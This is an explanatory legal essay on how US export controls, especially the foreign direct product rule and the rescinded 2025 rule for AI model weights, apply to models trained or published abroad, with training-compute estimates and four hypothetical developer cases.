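# How far US export controls reach AI model weights trained or published abroad

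## What US export controls cover and how weights are made and shared

US export controls are federal rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and foreign people. Most of them concern items with both civilian and military uses. They can also apply to sales outside the United States. A company that builds a machine in one foreign country and sells it to a buyer in another may need a US licence if American technology went into making it. In recent years the US government has applied these rules to artificial intelligence, first to the chips that developers use to train models and then to the models themselves.

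Models are harder to control because a model is a file that anyone holding it can copy, and a foreign developer may train and publish one without dealing with an American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the controls, added the weights of very large models to its control list in January 2025 but never enforced the rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS regulation mostly about chips and rented computing, formally withdrew it in November 2026. (Because of an executive order, US rules now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older ones used "artificial intelligence".) Any US claim over a foreign model therefore has to rest on some other connection to the US, and the possible connections vary considerably in strength.

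### Weights, and three ways to share them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A computer repeatedly runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The model's architecture determines how the numbers combine. According to a footnote in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, weights and architecture together are the entire working model. An architecture may take only a few pages of code, while a large set of weights takes weeks or months of computing to produce. Once produced, the weights can be copied like any other file.

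A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open weights once other people have copies. The developer can also keep the weights closed and send a copy to one customer under contract. That customer then has the whole model and can run it, retrain it and, even if the contract forbids it, pass it on.

Selling access to a model differs from sharing its weights because the weights stay on the developer's servers. The user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer. The Harvard Law Review essay stresses that the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The developer can also close the account at any time. However, a customer who collects enough answers can still train another model on them, a practice known as distillation. Whether access counts as an export came into dispute in June 2026, when the Commerce Department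 ordered the US developer Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two of its models.

### Estimating training compute

Regulators who want to single out powerful models need a measure of size, and the usual one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads in training. The factor of six has a simple origin, which *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models improve with scale, sets out. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when text passes forward through the model. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs about twice as much again.

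Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 8 billion parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, reports that the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. Multiplying 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) gives roughly 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The threshold in the January 2025 rule was 10^26 operations, nearly sixty times as many.

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N in the formula should count only the active ones. *ÜberWeb* lists Trinity Large at 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, with 17 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^24. Using all 400 billion would give a figure about thirty times too high.

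It also leaves out some operations. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds two terms to its own accounts. The first is two operations per teacher parameter per token when a larger "teacher" model scores the training text in distillation, and the second is two per parameter for every token that the model in training generates. Developers also differ in which stages they count, so two people can honestly give different totals for the same model. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, counts distillation and fine-tuning but excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Its figures for rival models come from public reports that do not all count the same stages.

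Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing models for national use, applies both methods because the EU's AI Act recognises both, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations. In one small run, eight chips worked for 900 seconds at 30% of a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, which makes 4.86 × 10^18 operations. The 30% utilisation figure is the weak point. For a larger model, utilisation figures measured stage by stage gave a total about 2.2 times higher than a flat 30% would have. An error of that size hardly matters for a model far below a legal threshold, but it could determine whether a model close to the threshold counts as above it.

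### The statute and the regulations

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the Commerce Department's controls on commercial items with military potential, which BIS administers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) distinguishes these controls from the State Department's licensing of weapons exports and the Treasury Department's economic sanctions. Under the Act's *Statement of policy* in the U.S. Code, officials are to use export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact, and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy.

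The controls apply mainly to items, which the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines as commodities, software or technology. Weights fit best under technology, which BIS defines as information necessary for, among other things, the development, production or use of an item. BIS took that view in its 2025 rule, and the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to the weights themselves is "probably" a release of technology.

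The main verbs are easiest to follow with one file. Suppose a laboratory in California holds a set of weights that counts as controlled technology. The definitions in BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter of the EAR on their scope, then work like this:

- The laboratory sends the file to a server in Toronto. That is an export, a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner".
- The laboratory opens the file to an Indian engineer at the next desk, who is in California on a work visa. That is a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
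- The Toronto recipient forwards the file to Berlin. That is a reexport.
- The Toronto recipient hands it to another firm in Toronto, or puts it to a new use there. That is an in-country transfer.

A deemed export requires a release, which happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or receives it in an oral or written exchange. Deemed exports cover technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form a machine runs. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end to the standard BIS sets, nobody else gets the means of decryption, and the sender does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. A company can move its own weights between foreign data centres under these conditions.

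The rules on reexports and in-country transfers apply only to items "subject to the EAR", meaning items within the regulations' legal reach. BIS lists five groups of such items. The first two are everything physically in the United States, including goods passing through, and every US-origin item anywhere in the world. The third is foreign-made items that contain more than a set share of controlled US content. The share is 25% of the item's value for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily embargoed ones, but for some sensitive items any amount is enough. The last two groups, covered by the foreign direct product rule, are foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, and items made by a plant that is itself such a product. Technology that its owner has published without restrictions on its further spread generally falls outside the regulations,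 wherever it came from.

### From the control list to a licence

Items subject to the EAR need a licence only when a specific rule requires one, and the most common source of such requirements is the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read these numbers. In 4E091, the entry for model weights that BIS created in 2025, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology; the remaining digits indicate the type of control and the entry's place in sequence. An entry describes the item, gives the reasons for controlling it (such as national security, missile technology or regional stability) and lists the available exceptions.

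The exporter then looks up the destination in a chart that shows which reasons for control apply to each country. BIS gives the example of a hypothetical item worth $10,000 and bound for Chad, which is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. One exception listed in the item's entry has a $5,000 limit, so the exporter has to try another exception or apply for a licence.

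A licence requirement is in effect a ban that BIS can lift for a particular transaction. How restrictive it is depends on the review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case decision. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List are classed as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence, though they may need one because of the recipient or the intended use. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without changing the public list.

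### Four grounds for reaching abroad

The Act gives the President two separate powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section, the President controls the movement of items subject to US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". The President also controls the activities of US persons, "wherever located", when these relate to weapons of mass destruction, foreign military or intelligence services and a few other subjects. Treasury's powers come from other laws. Together, these tools rest on four different grounds.

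The least controversial basis for jurisdiction is where the act happens. A government may regulate what people do on its soil, and the controls on exports and deemed exports need no other basis, so they apply to a laboratory in California but not to one in Paris.

US controls reach furthest when they are based on what an item was made with, because they can then bind a foreigner who acts abroad and has had no contact with Americans. The foreign direct product rule, the content thresholds and the controls on reexporting chips all rest on this ground. The Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign parties, also belongs in this group. It restricts sending listed companies items subject to the EAR, so its effect on a developer depends on how much the developer needs those items.

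The third ground is who acts. The controls on US persons' activities rest on this ground, and they can apply even when no American item is involved. For most of the relevant controls, BIS counts as a US person any citizen, permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee, any company organised under US law, including its foreign branches, and anyone who is in the United States. An American engineer working in Singapore is therefore still a US person, but a subsidiary incorporated abroad is not. The Indian engineer in California is a foreign person when the laboratory shows her controlled technology, and a US person when she helps with somebody else's project.

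The outbound investment rule is based on whose money is involved. These Treasury regulations ban some US investments in foreign technology companies and require notice of others. The rule binds the investor, so it overlaps with the third ground, but it restricts financing rather than technical help. Treasury sanctions draw on both grounds, because they forbid Americans to deal with a named party and freeze its property within US reach.

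All of these boundaries can change. In Part 734, BIS describes how far it has exercised its authority but expressly leaves open how far that authority goes, so officials may be able to extend some controls without a new statute. A company that follows the EAR must still obey the law of the country it works in, and obeying that law does not excuse it from the EAR.

### Four test cases

Four invented developers separate these grounds from one another.

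| Case | Developer | Training | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A French company | In France, on Nvidia chips | Closed; the company sells a copy to a customer in Brazil |
| B | A Chinese company | In Malaysia, on rented Nvidia chips | Published |
| C | A Chinese company | In China, on Huawei chips | Published |
| D | A Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore, with US engineers and a US venture investor | In Singapore, partly on the outputs of a US model | Closed |

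Nvidia is an American chip designer, and Huawei is a Chinese technology company. Cases A, B and C involve no American staff or investors. Case D does not specify a make of chip, because its American links are its people, money and training data. None of the four cases specifies the amount of training compute, so where a rule has a threshold, the outcome can depend on the size of the model.

Location also matters. China, including Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore are not in the group, but since 19 November 2026 exporting advanced chips to them and two other countries has required a US licence because BIS sees a risk of diversion.

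## The foreign direct product rule and the 2025 rule for model weights

A foreign direct product rule brings an item under the EAR because of how it was made, even if it contains no American parts and its maker employs no Americans. If a factory in Taiwan etches a chip on machines derived from listed American technology, the chip can be subject to the EAR, and whoever ships it onward may need a US licence. In January 2025 BIS extended this reasoning from chips to model weights trained on them, which is the most direct legal claim the United States has made over models trained abroad.

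### Two routes to being a direct product

The EAR define a direct product as the immediate product, including a process or service, of using technology or software. Each direct product rule has its own paragraph in section 734.9, with its own list of products and destinations. The paragraph on advanced chips, printed in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), contains both usual routes.

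One way to make a direct product is to use the American technology itself. For example, if a Korean company receives controlled US design files and builds a chip from them, the chip is a direct product of those files.

A chip can also qualify if the plant that makes it, or a "major component" of that plant, is a direct product of US technology. If the Korean company draws up its own design but sends it to a plant whose etching machine is such a product, the chip qualifies. The EAR define a major component as equipment essential to producing an item, including testing equipment, so a single indispensable machine can be enough. This route gives the rule its reach in the chip industry, where few advanced factories can do without American tools.

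As with anything else subject to the EAR, falling under the rule does not by itself mean that the shipper needs a licence.

### From Huawei to advanced chips

BIS has had a rule of this kind for decades, but it became a central tool in the campaign against Huawei. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, which cut the company off from items subject to the EAR. Huawei kept designing its own chips and ordering them from factories in Taiwan, largely outside US reach. In May 2020 BIS wrote a direct product rule for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with listed US technology or equipment. In August it widened the rule to cover other companies' chips when Huawei was a party to the transaction. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped supplying it.

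The October 2022 rules on advanced chips and supercomputers covered types of product bound for particular places or uses, and no longer depended on naming a company. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added destinations and began to require licences worldwide when the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and, by the count in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, two new direct product rules.

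The January 2025 rule then removed the geographic limits from the chip paragraph. The rule's new claim of jurisdiction over weights depended on this change. A chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to France had previously fallen outside the chip paragraph because France was not a listed destination. Unless the chip was subject to the EAR on some other ground, weights trained on it could not gain a connection to the United States through it.

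### Why the rule on US content misses weights

The de minimis rule applies US export controls to foreign-made goods when their share of controlled US content exceeds a set limit. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* lists it separately from the direct product rule. If a French company builds a $10 million machine with $2 million of controlled American components, the US share is 20%. The de minimis rule does not cover a sale of that machine to Brazil, where the usual 25% limit applies, but it does cover a sale to a country where the limit is 10%.

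The calculation of US content usually gives zero for model weights. A developer may train a model on several hundred million dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, but none of that hardware becomes part of the file, so its value is not counted. The result could be different for a foreign developer who started from a copy of controlled American weights, since the new file might incorporate US technology. To cover models trained abroad from scratch, BIS needed a rule based on how the weights were produced. A direct product rule does this, and it sets no minimum percentage for the American contribution.

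### Paragraph (l), condition by condition

BIS put the rule for weights in section 734.9(l). It made foreign-produced weights subject to the EAR if they met four conditions.

- The weights had to fall within control-list entry 4E091, which covered only very large models that nobody had published.
- A complete plant, or a major component of one, located outside the United States had to have produced them.
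- That plant or component had to be subject to the EAR and listed in one of nine control-list entries for advanced chips, computers and related equipment. It did not matter where the equipment itself came from.
- The weights had to be destined for any location worldwide, which in practice was no limit at all.

The top category of 3A090, the main chip entry, covers chips that score at least 4,800 on BIS's index of processing performance, or at least 1,600 if their performance is high enough for their area. Paragraph (l) referred to the whole entry, so it also covered the slower category. The paragraph set no minimum for how much of the training had to take place on listed chips.

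A note added that foreign-produced weights include weights modified after initial training, by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision so the model needs less hardware). BIS explained that a developer could not remove a covered model from the controls by fine-tuning it on unlisted equipment. WilmerHale reads the note to mean also that a large model trained entirely on unlisted chips would come under the EAR once someone abroad fine-tuned or quantized it on listed ones. The wording allows that reading, although quantizing a model takes a tiny fraction of the work of training it.

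### Which models were on the list

Entry 4E091 covered the parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters meant any value learned in training. The count included operations from the initial training and all later training, but not from collecting and preparing the data. The method in BIS's technical note gives the same 6 × N × D estimate that developers use.

BIS chose training compute as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It said it set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below that level were already on servers around the world and foreign developers could supply them, so controlling them would have been ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation of models to considerably lower the barriers to weapons development and cyberattacks.

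The count could also include work done on another model. Developers often train on text that an existing model has generated, and a count limited to the last training run would miss the compute behind that text. Under BIS's test, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Where several closed models had each supplied data, only the one with the largest training run counted, and no operation was counted twice.

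A small increase in the share of training that uses a closed model's data can sharply raise the total. For example, a developer might spend 4 × 10^25 operations on its own training and use data from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. If 8% of the developer's training operations use that data, the total stays at 4 × 10^25, well under the threshold. At 12%, it jumps to at least 2.4 × 10^26. A developer abroad may be unable to calculate its total, because companies with closed models often keep their training compute secret.

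### A threshold that moved with published models

The entry did not cover weights that were "published", as the EAR defines that word. BIS's reasons were that it knew of no open model trained on more than 10^26 operations, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that small companies and safety researchers benefited from open weights.

BIS also exempted some closed models, reasoning that nobody has a reason to steal a model if a stronger one is free to download. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer than K operations, where K is the number a developer would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. The most advanced published model was determined by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 or K, whichever was larger.

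Suppose K is 9 × 10^25 and the threshold is 10^26. A company holds a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which is on the list. Then someone anywhere in the world publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations that outperforms all other published models.

The closed model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, is exempt only if K is above that figure, which is 60% of the 5 × 10^26 the publisher used. If the publisher trained about as efficiently as public knowledge allows, K is also 5 × 10^26 and the closed model is exempt. If published research shows how to reach the same scores with half the compute, K is 2.5 × 10^26 and the closed model stays on the list. BIS added that K should not fall when methods improved later, so an exemption, once gained, would last.

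An exporter could apply the test on its own, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a classification.

The test does not quite fit BIS's reason for it, because it compares amounts of compute and does not measure the closed model's capability. BIS observed that developers of closed models had private techniques that drew more capability from the same compute. A company with such techniques could use 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that outperformed everything published and was therefore attractive to thieves, but the model would still be exempt if K were 5 × 10^26. A less efficient developer with a weaker model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations would need a licence. A Chinese company could also lift the control on American closed models by publishing a strong enough model of its own.

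### Models built on published weights

BIS exempted closed models made by further training open weights, as long as the additional training stayed within a limit. Summaries of the rule differ on the limit. The control-list entry, which is the operative text, sets it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of K, whichever is higher. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same two numbers. WilmerHale gives 10^25 and 10%, and BIS's own introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25 instead of 2.5 × 10^25. The entry uses 10% only in its test for generated data.

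Sources also differ on what the percentage is a share of. Perkins Coie describes it as a share of the total training operations, and an article in the National Law Review as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. The article is closer, but the entry refers to K, the number of operations needed to match that model efficiently, which may be lower than the number its developer used. The number of operations used to train the model that the company started from does not matter.

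Suppose again that K is 9 × 10^25, and that a company takes a published model that required that many operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the general threshold. The limit on added operations is the flat figure of 2.5 × 10^25, because it is higher than a quarter of K (2.25 × 10^25). The company is within that limit and needs no licence. Under WilmerHale's figures, the limit would be 10^25 and the same model would need a licence. If the company added 3 × 10^25 operations, it would exceed the limit under either set of figures.

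The percentage sets the limit once K passes 10^26. If K is 5 × 10^26, the limit is 1.25 × 10^26. A company could then take a published model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and add another 10^26, and the result would stay exempt even though its total of 6 × 10^26 is above K. If K were only 2.5 × 10^26, because published methods had become more efficient than the publisher's, the limit would be 6.25 × 10^25 and the company would have exceeded it.

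### Licences, favoured countries and cloud providers

Weights on the list needed a licence for every destination. BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and 18 favoured countries: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS justified the strictness by arguing that after even one failure, the group that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep them permanently, and nobody could reliably stop further copies.

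A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization relaxed this for companies from the favoured countries. They could receive weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, if they stored the weights in a facility meeting BIS's security conditions. For example, a German company could use the exception for a data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not.

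AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an archive of AI legislation, includes the full list of conditions. The company had to keep the weights on dedicated devices, vet the people with access to them, and limit the rate at which data could leave through any connection to the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the connection had to go through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is roughly 63 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

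BIS also made an exception to the deemed-export rule that let companies based in the favoured countries show the weights to permanent regular employees of any nationality without a licence for each one. The 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on selling access to a model through an online interface.

BIS warned cloud providers through a new "red flag", an entry in its guidance on suspicious transactions. It applied when a provider helped train a listed model for a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the favoured countries. BIS saw a substantial risk that such a customer would send the weights somewhere that required a licence. If the customer did so without one, BIS would regard the provider as having aided and abetted the violation. Providers were therefore to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for the licence or tell the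 customer to. WilmerHale points out that aiding and abetting is a strict-liability offence under the EAR, so BIS need not prove that the provider knew it was doing wrong. This would have given providers good reason to turn some customers away, which may have been a more effective restraint than the duty on developers.

### Is a data centre a plant?

"Plant" suggests a factory, and model training has no assembly line. The legal argument for paragraph (l) needs five premises.

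1. The Export Control Reform Act lets the President regulate reexports of items subject to US jurisdiction, by foreigners as well as Americans.
2. Weights are such an item, because they are technology.
3. A foreign-made item comes under US jurisdiction if the plant that produced it has a sufficient connection to the United States.
4. A data centre full of listed chips is a plant of that kind, and the chips are its major components.
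5. Training produces the weights directly.

If all five hold, weights trained abroad on listed chips are within US jurisdiction. BIS argued this briefly, writing that chips and servers were critical to producing the weights and would count as major components. It also claimed that nobody could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips and related equipment.

The statutory text supports the first premise most clearly. One objection to the second is that "technology" in the EAR means information for developing, producing or using some other item, whereas weights are the working part of a program. BIS described AI models as software programs in the introduction to the rule. But the Act also covers software, so a court that accepted the objection might reclassify the weights as software without removing them from BIS's authority. In practice, BIS would lose its deemed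 export controls on the weights, because those controls do not cover software in the form a machine runs.

BIS had already stopped limiting the word "plant" to places that make physical goods. The paragraph on advanced chips includes technology for developing and producing chips among the things that a foreign plant can produce. If a plant can produce information, a building full of computers could plausibly count as one. This answers the objection that the fourth premise departs from ordinary usage, in which a plant makes physical goods.

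The fifth premise is easier to challenge. A model depends heavily on its training data and its developers' code and judgement, none of which need come from the US. Defenders can answer that a chip depends as much on its design, yet BIS treats it as the product of the factory's machines. But by that reasoning, animated films and weather forecasts are also products of a data centre, and chips are a major component for almost everything people compute. Only the list of products, which BIS writes, kept paragraph (l) from covering all of it.

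This leads to a broader objection to the third premise, on which the case depends most. In the factory route of the chip rule, the plant or its major component must be a direct product of US-origin technology or software. Paragraph (l) required only that the chips be listed and subject to the EAR. A chip may be subject to the EAR solely because a Taiwanese factory made it on machines derived from American technology. The claim over a French model could then rest on a chain from American technology to a machine, then to a chip, then to the weights. Each link is defensible, but the Act refers only to "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and sets no obvious limit on where such a chain must end.

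BIS could reply that Congress knew how it read its jurisdiction and did not object, because a direct product rule was already in the regulations in 2018, when Congress passed the Act and kept the existing regulations in force. That argument supports the rule as it stood in 2018 better than it supports each later extension. Cremean finds authority for extending jurisdiction abroad in another part of the Act, section 4817(b), which directs the Commerce Department to control emerging and foundational technologies. BIS instead cited its general powers over reexports and licensing as its authority for the 2025 rule.

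No court has ruled on any of this. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) would help a challenger, because it requires judges to interpret statutes themselves and not defer to an agency merely because the text is unclear. But the Act exempts BIS's work from the statute companies normally use to sue federal agencies, and courts are cautious about national security. A foreign developer would also need a reason to sue in the United States. The argument looks sound under the EAR, whose definitions BIS can rewrite, but uncertain under the Act, which BIS cannot change. BIS would probably have won most disputes because few companies would have risked their chip supply to challenge it.

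### The four cases under the 2025 rule

If paragraph (l) had been in force, none of the invented developers would have had to do anything for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, counted as BIS required. The rest of this analysis assumes that each model was above that threshold, and above K while it was closed.

Case A is the situation BIS had in mind. The French company trained on Nvidia chips, which the worldwide chip rule made subject to the EAR, so its weights were subject to the EAR too. Sending a copy to Brazil would have been a reexport. Although France was a favoured country, the licence exception would not have applied, because eligibility depended on the recipient, and a Brazilian customer with no parent in a favoured country did not qualify. BIS would have reviewed a licence application with a presumption of denial. The company could have sold the same customer online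 access without a licence, or sent the weights to a secure data centre that a Canadian company ran in Brazil.

In case B the weights were no longer on the list once the Chinese company published them. Until then they were closed weights produced in Malaysia on listed chips, and sending them to the company's head office in China would have required a licence that BIS would presumably have refused. Even the handover from the cloud provider to the company inside Malaysia might have counted as an in-country transfer, because BIS's guidance to providers describes the weights as passing to the customer when training ends. Publishing directly from the Malaysian servers looks safer. The security guidelines in the AGORA copy end with a statement that they do not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights. The Malaysian provider would still have had a red flag to deal with before training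 began.

Publication also settles case C, in which the Chinese company trained in China on Huawei chips. If the company had kept the weights closed, they could still have met every condition in paragraph (l) without anyone having bought an American product. A Huawei chip is subject to the EAR if the factory that made it used equipment derived from listed US technology, and Huawei's fastest chips meet the performance limits for listed chips. Enforcing the controls against a company in China that sold the model to another company in China would have been difficult, however.

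The outcome in Case D depends on facts the description does not give. Paragraph (l) was about equipment, so the Singapore laboratory's American engineers and investor were irrelevant to it. If the laboratory used unlisted chips throughout, the rule did not apply. If it used listed chips, the outcome could have depended on how much it relied on a US model's outputs. Using them for more than 10% of its training would have added the US model's training compute to the total. Once on the list, the weights could have stayed on the laboratory's servers in Singapore, but the laboratory would have needed a licence to send them to its Chinese owner or show them to a Chinese engineer in Singapore. The EAR call the latter a deemed reexport, and the exception for permanent employees did not extend to companies with a Chinese parent.

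### Rescission and what restoring the rule would take

BIS never applied the 2025 rule for model weights to a real company. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported at the time that BIS planned to publish a formal notice and issue a replacement.

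Formal rescission took another eighteen months. In the meantime, paragraph (l) and entry 4E091 remained in the regulations, and foreign developers who ignored them were relying on a promise of non-enforcement. Morrison Foerster dates the filing of BIS's new rule to 16 November 2026 and its entry into force to 19 November. The rule, which is mainly about chips and rented computing, rescinds the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the "other regulatory changes" that the 2025 rule had made, which included paragraph (l) and entry 4E091. American closed weights are still subject to the EAR as US-origin items, but no entry on the control list is specific to them. The French company in case A no longer needs a US licence merely because it trained on Nvidia chips.

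BIS could restore the rule without Congress. It issued the 2025 rule without prior public comment, because the Act exempts it from seeking comment, and it could do so again. It would have to write a new control-list entry, a licence requirement and a direct product paragraph. It would also have to make sure that chips in countries such as France were subject to the EAR, which the chip paragraph did not ensure before 2025. An is-informed letter would be quicker, but it can only impose a licence requirement on items already within US jurisdiction and cannot extend that jurisdiction to foreign weights. BIS would also need to reconsider the numerical thresholds, because one tied to the best published model would start from whatever level open models had reached by then. Congress could make the claim to jurisdiction more secure by stating in the Act that weights trained on controlled chips are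 subject to it, which would answer most of the statutory objections.

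## Published weights and the limits of the regulations

Even if BIS restored the 2025 rule, the rule would not cover any model that the public can download. Entry 4E091 excluded published models, but this exclusion was largely redundant because section 734.7, an older and broader provision, already puts published technology and software outside the EAR.

### The test

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Anyone who obtains the item must therefore be free to pass it on. BIS's examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and posting on a public website. They also include work submitted to editors, reviewers, conference organisers or certain researchers with the intention of making it public once accepted. Other methods can qualify,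 because "such as" introduces the list.

The section covers both technology and software, so the dispute over whether weights are technology or software doesn't matter here. Nor does it matter who made the model or where it was made, so a model published by Alibaba is treated the same way as one published by an American company. The exclusion overrides most of the grounds on which an item can become subject to the EAR, including American origin, production on American chips and presence on a server in the United States.

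One reason for the exclusion is that a licence requirement cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from getting what it can download. Another is constitutional, and the Harvard Law Review essay traces the exclusion, and a similar exemption for informational materials in sanctions law, to First Amendment values of free access to information. A third is diplomatic, since a narrower American definition would depart from what US partners have agreed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security last rewrote the definition, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it noted that the wording was substantially the same as that of four multilateral control groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on dual-use goods.

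### Hard examples

Most open weights come with a licence. According to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley's guide for companies, the terms often cover commercial use, attribution and redistribution. Only the redistribution terms clearly bear on whether a model counts as published. A duty to credit the developer does not stop anyone from passing the file on, and a ban on commercial use limits what recipients do with the model rather than who can have it. A clause forbidding recipients to share copies is a restriction on further dissemination, so a model released on those terms is probably not published, however many people have downloaded it.

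The developer could reply that a no-sharing clause might be harmless if it only repeats what copyright provides. Copyright already forbids most copying of a library book, and BIS wrote in 2016 that copyright protections are not the kind of restriction it means. But it is unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, and a contract can forbid much that copyright does not. A developer can therefore change a model's export status by changing its licence. RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released its K3 model on more restrictive terms than K2. An American company making such a change would have to check whether the new terms limited redistribution.

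Sign-up forms can also make it unclear whether weights count as published. The University of Washington's compliance page *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website as one "with no access controls". That is stricter than the text of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which accepts subscriptions if anyone who wants one can have one. BIS also confirmed, in its answers to questions about the 2016 rule, that a library with access controls for physical security is still open to the public. A sign-up form should therefore be acceptable if it admits everyone, but probably not if it lets the developer turn applicants away. A developer who blocks Chinese users out of caution may weaken its own claim to have published the weights.

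A release to selected researchers usually does not count as publication. Sending weights to twenty chosen laboratories under a confidentiality agreement, for example, is an ordinary transfer. BIS makes an exception for submissions to researchers doing fundamental research, provided the developer intends to publish the material. It defines fundamental research as research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A developer that sends out weights with a draft paper, intending to publish both, might qualify, but one that wants the researchers' help in deciding whether to publish probably does not, because it does not yet intend to publish.

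The definition of "published" does not require the owner's consent. A commenter pointed this out to BIS in 2016, and BIS agreed, adding only that other laws deal with unauthorised publication. On that reading, if a thief copies a closed model and posts its weights on a public site, the weights are published and anyone may send them anywhere without an export licence. The thief may still have committed several crimes, including an unlicensed export if the file needed a licence and left the country before it became public. A court might decide that the weights are not published because the trade secret's owner never lifted its restrictions, but BIS's answer makes that argument difficult.

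Posting weights for a single day appears to be enough to publish them, since the test is whether the item "has been made available", and nothing in the section restores export controls if the developer later withdraws them. Another commenter called internet posting a loophole because a site may be obscure and BIS set no minimum time, but BIS made no change. The rule matches what happens in practice, since developers lose control of weights once they are published (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

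Fine-tuning a published model produces new weights, which remain unpublished if the developer keeps them private. If a company in Texas fine-tunes a published Chinese model and keeps the result private, the new weights are subject to the EAR, while the original remains outside the EAR because it is published. If a company in Brazil does the same, the new weights are probably also outside the EAR, because they have no American origin and the published model contributes no controlled American content. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticizes controls of this kind for concentrating on the creation of models, when capability spreads mostly through fine-tuning and deployment.

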